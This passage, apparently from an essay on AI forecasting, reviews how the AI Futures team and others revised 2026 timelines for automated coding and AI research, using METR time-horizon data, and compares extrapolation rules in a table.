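During 2025, the AI Futures team moved its forecast dates later. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, expected the full automation of coding in 2029, and Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland had previously assumed METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After TH1.1 and the results for Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo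 cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) trusted the chart less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they point out that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their forecast dates hardly changed.

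On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

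The largest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic, in which METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI. The team converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which they calculated was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the team's most aggressive forecast, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

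A result so unlikely under a model may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If the true value were 1.3 and AI's share were still 80%, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.24. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so 1.24 would hardly have surprised him. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

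Because of Anthropic's redactions, few people can check which reading is right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra's call for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

Simple extrapolations put the new dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but most of them rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The team also kept only the simulated futures from its existing model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. Those futures were extreme outcomes of a model that had just failed, and the team could not firmly establish why it had failed. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later.

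thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people have gone from ignoring the possibility to treating it as the baseline.

The scenario looks much less accurate on task length. In a central run of the original model, the 80% horizon reached about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is a quarter to a sixth of that, the 80% horizon was 7 to 10 hours in September. It would have to double around four times in four months to reach 120 hours by the end of December. Naam compares the scenario with real work and finds that it overestimated the length of research tasks that AI can complete inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100, though its authors had warned that real work might differ from METR's tasks.

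### Three rules compared

Most of these forecasters extended the long-run slope, extended a recent one, or expected growth to slow. METR's chart allows two comparisons of these approaches, one over the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 and one over the 283 days from Claude Opus 4.5, at 4.9 hours, to GPT-6 Astra.

| Rule | February 2025 to February 2026 | November 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
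| Long-run slope (212 days) | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| Recent slope | 7 hours (four months) | 22 hours (131 days) or 44 hours (89 days) |
| Expected slowdown | no forecast found | 15 to 33 hours |
| Result | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The slowdown forecast is based on *METR Time Horizons*, which predicted that the fast pace would slow to a doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. The lower value assumes the slowdown began on 1 January 2026, and the higher value assumes it began on 1 July. A slowdown in 2027 would give the same 44 hours as the fast slope, so the forecast is hard to refute until its date has passed. The AI Futures team also predicted slower growth in early 2026, but by November it believed growth had sped up instead.

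METR published its 131-day and 89-day rates months before Astra's release, so the second comparison is a proper test of them. The 89-day rate was the most accurate, but if Astra's true horizon is 20 hours, the 131-day rate is more accurate. The long-run slope is too low in either case.

These successes and failures are overlapping evidence, because the two periods share some months and both come from METR's chart. Cotra, the LessWrong commenters, the Twitter poll's respondents and the AI Futures team were all predicting the same few models, so one burst of progress could make all their forecasts too low. The forecast for models answering without written reasoning also failed on Astra, the model that ends the second period. If each measure is counted once, there are perhaps four cases: METR's horizon, answers without written reasoning, SWE-bench Verified and MATH. Only METR's horizon can be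 used to compare the rules, and it covers about 18 months.

Growth was fast throughout those 18 months, so the steepest slope was bound to do well. Choosing the steepest slope would have failed badly for the compute used in training runs, where OpenAI's 2018 trend line proved far too steep.
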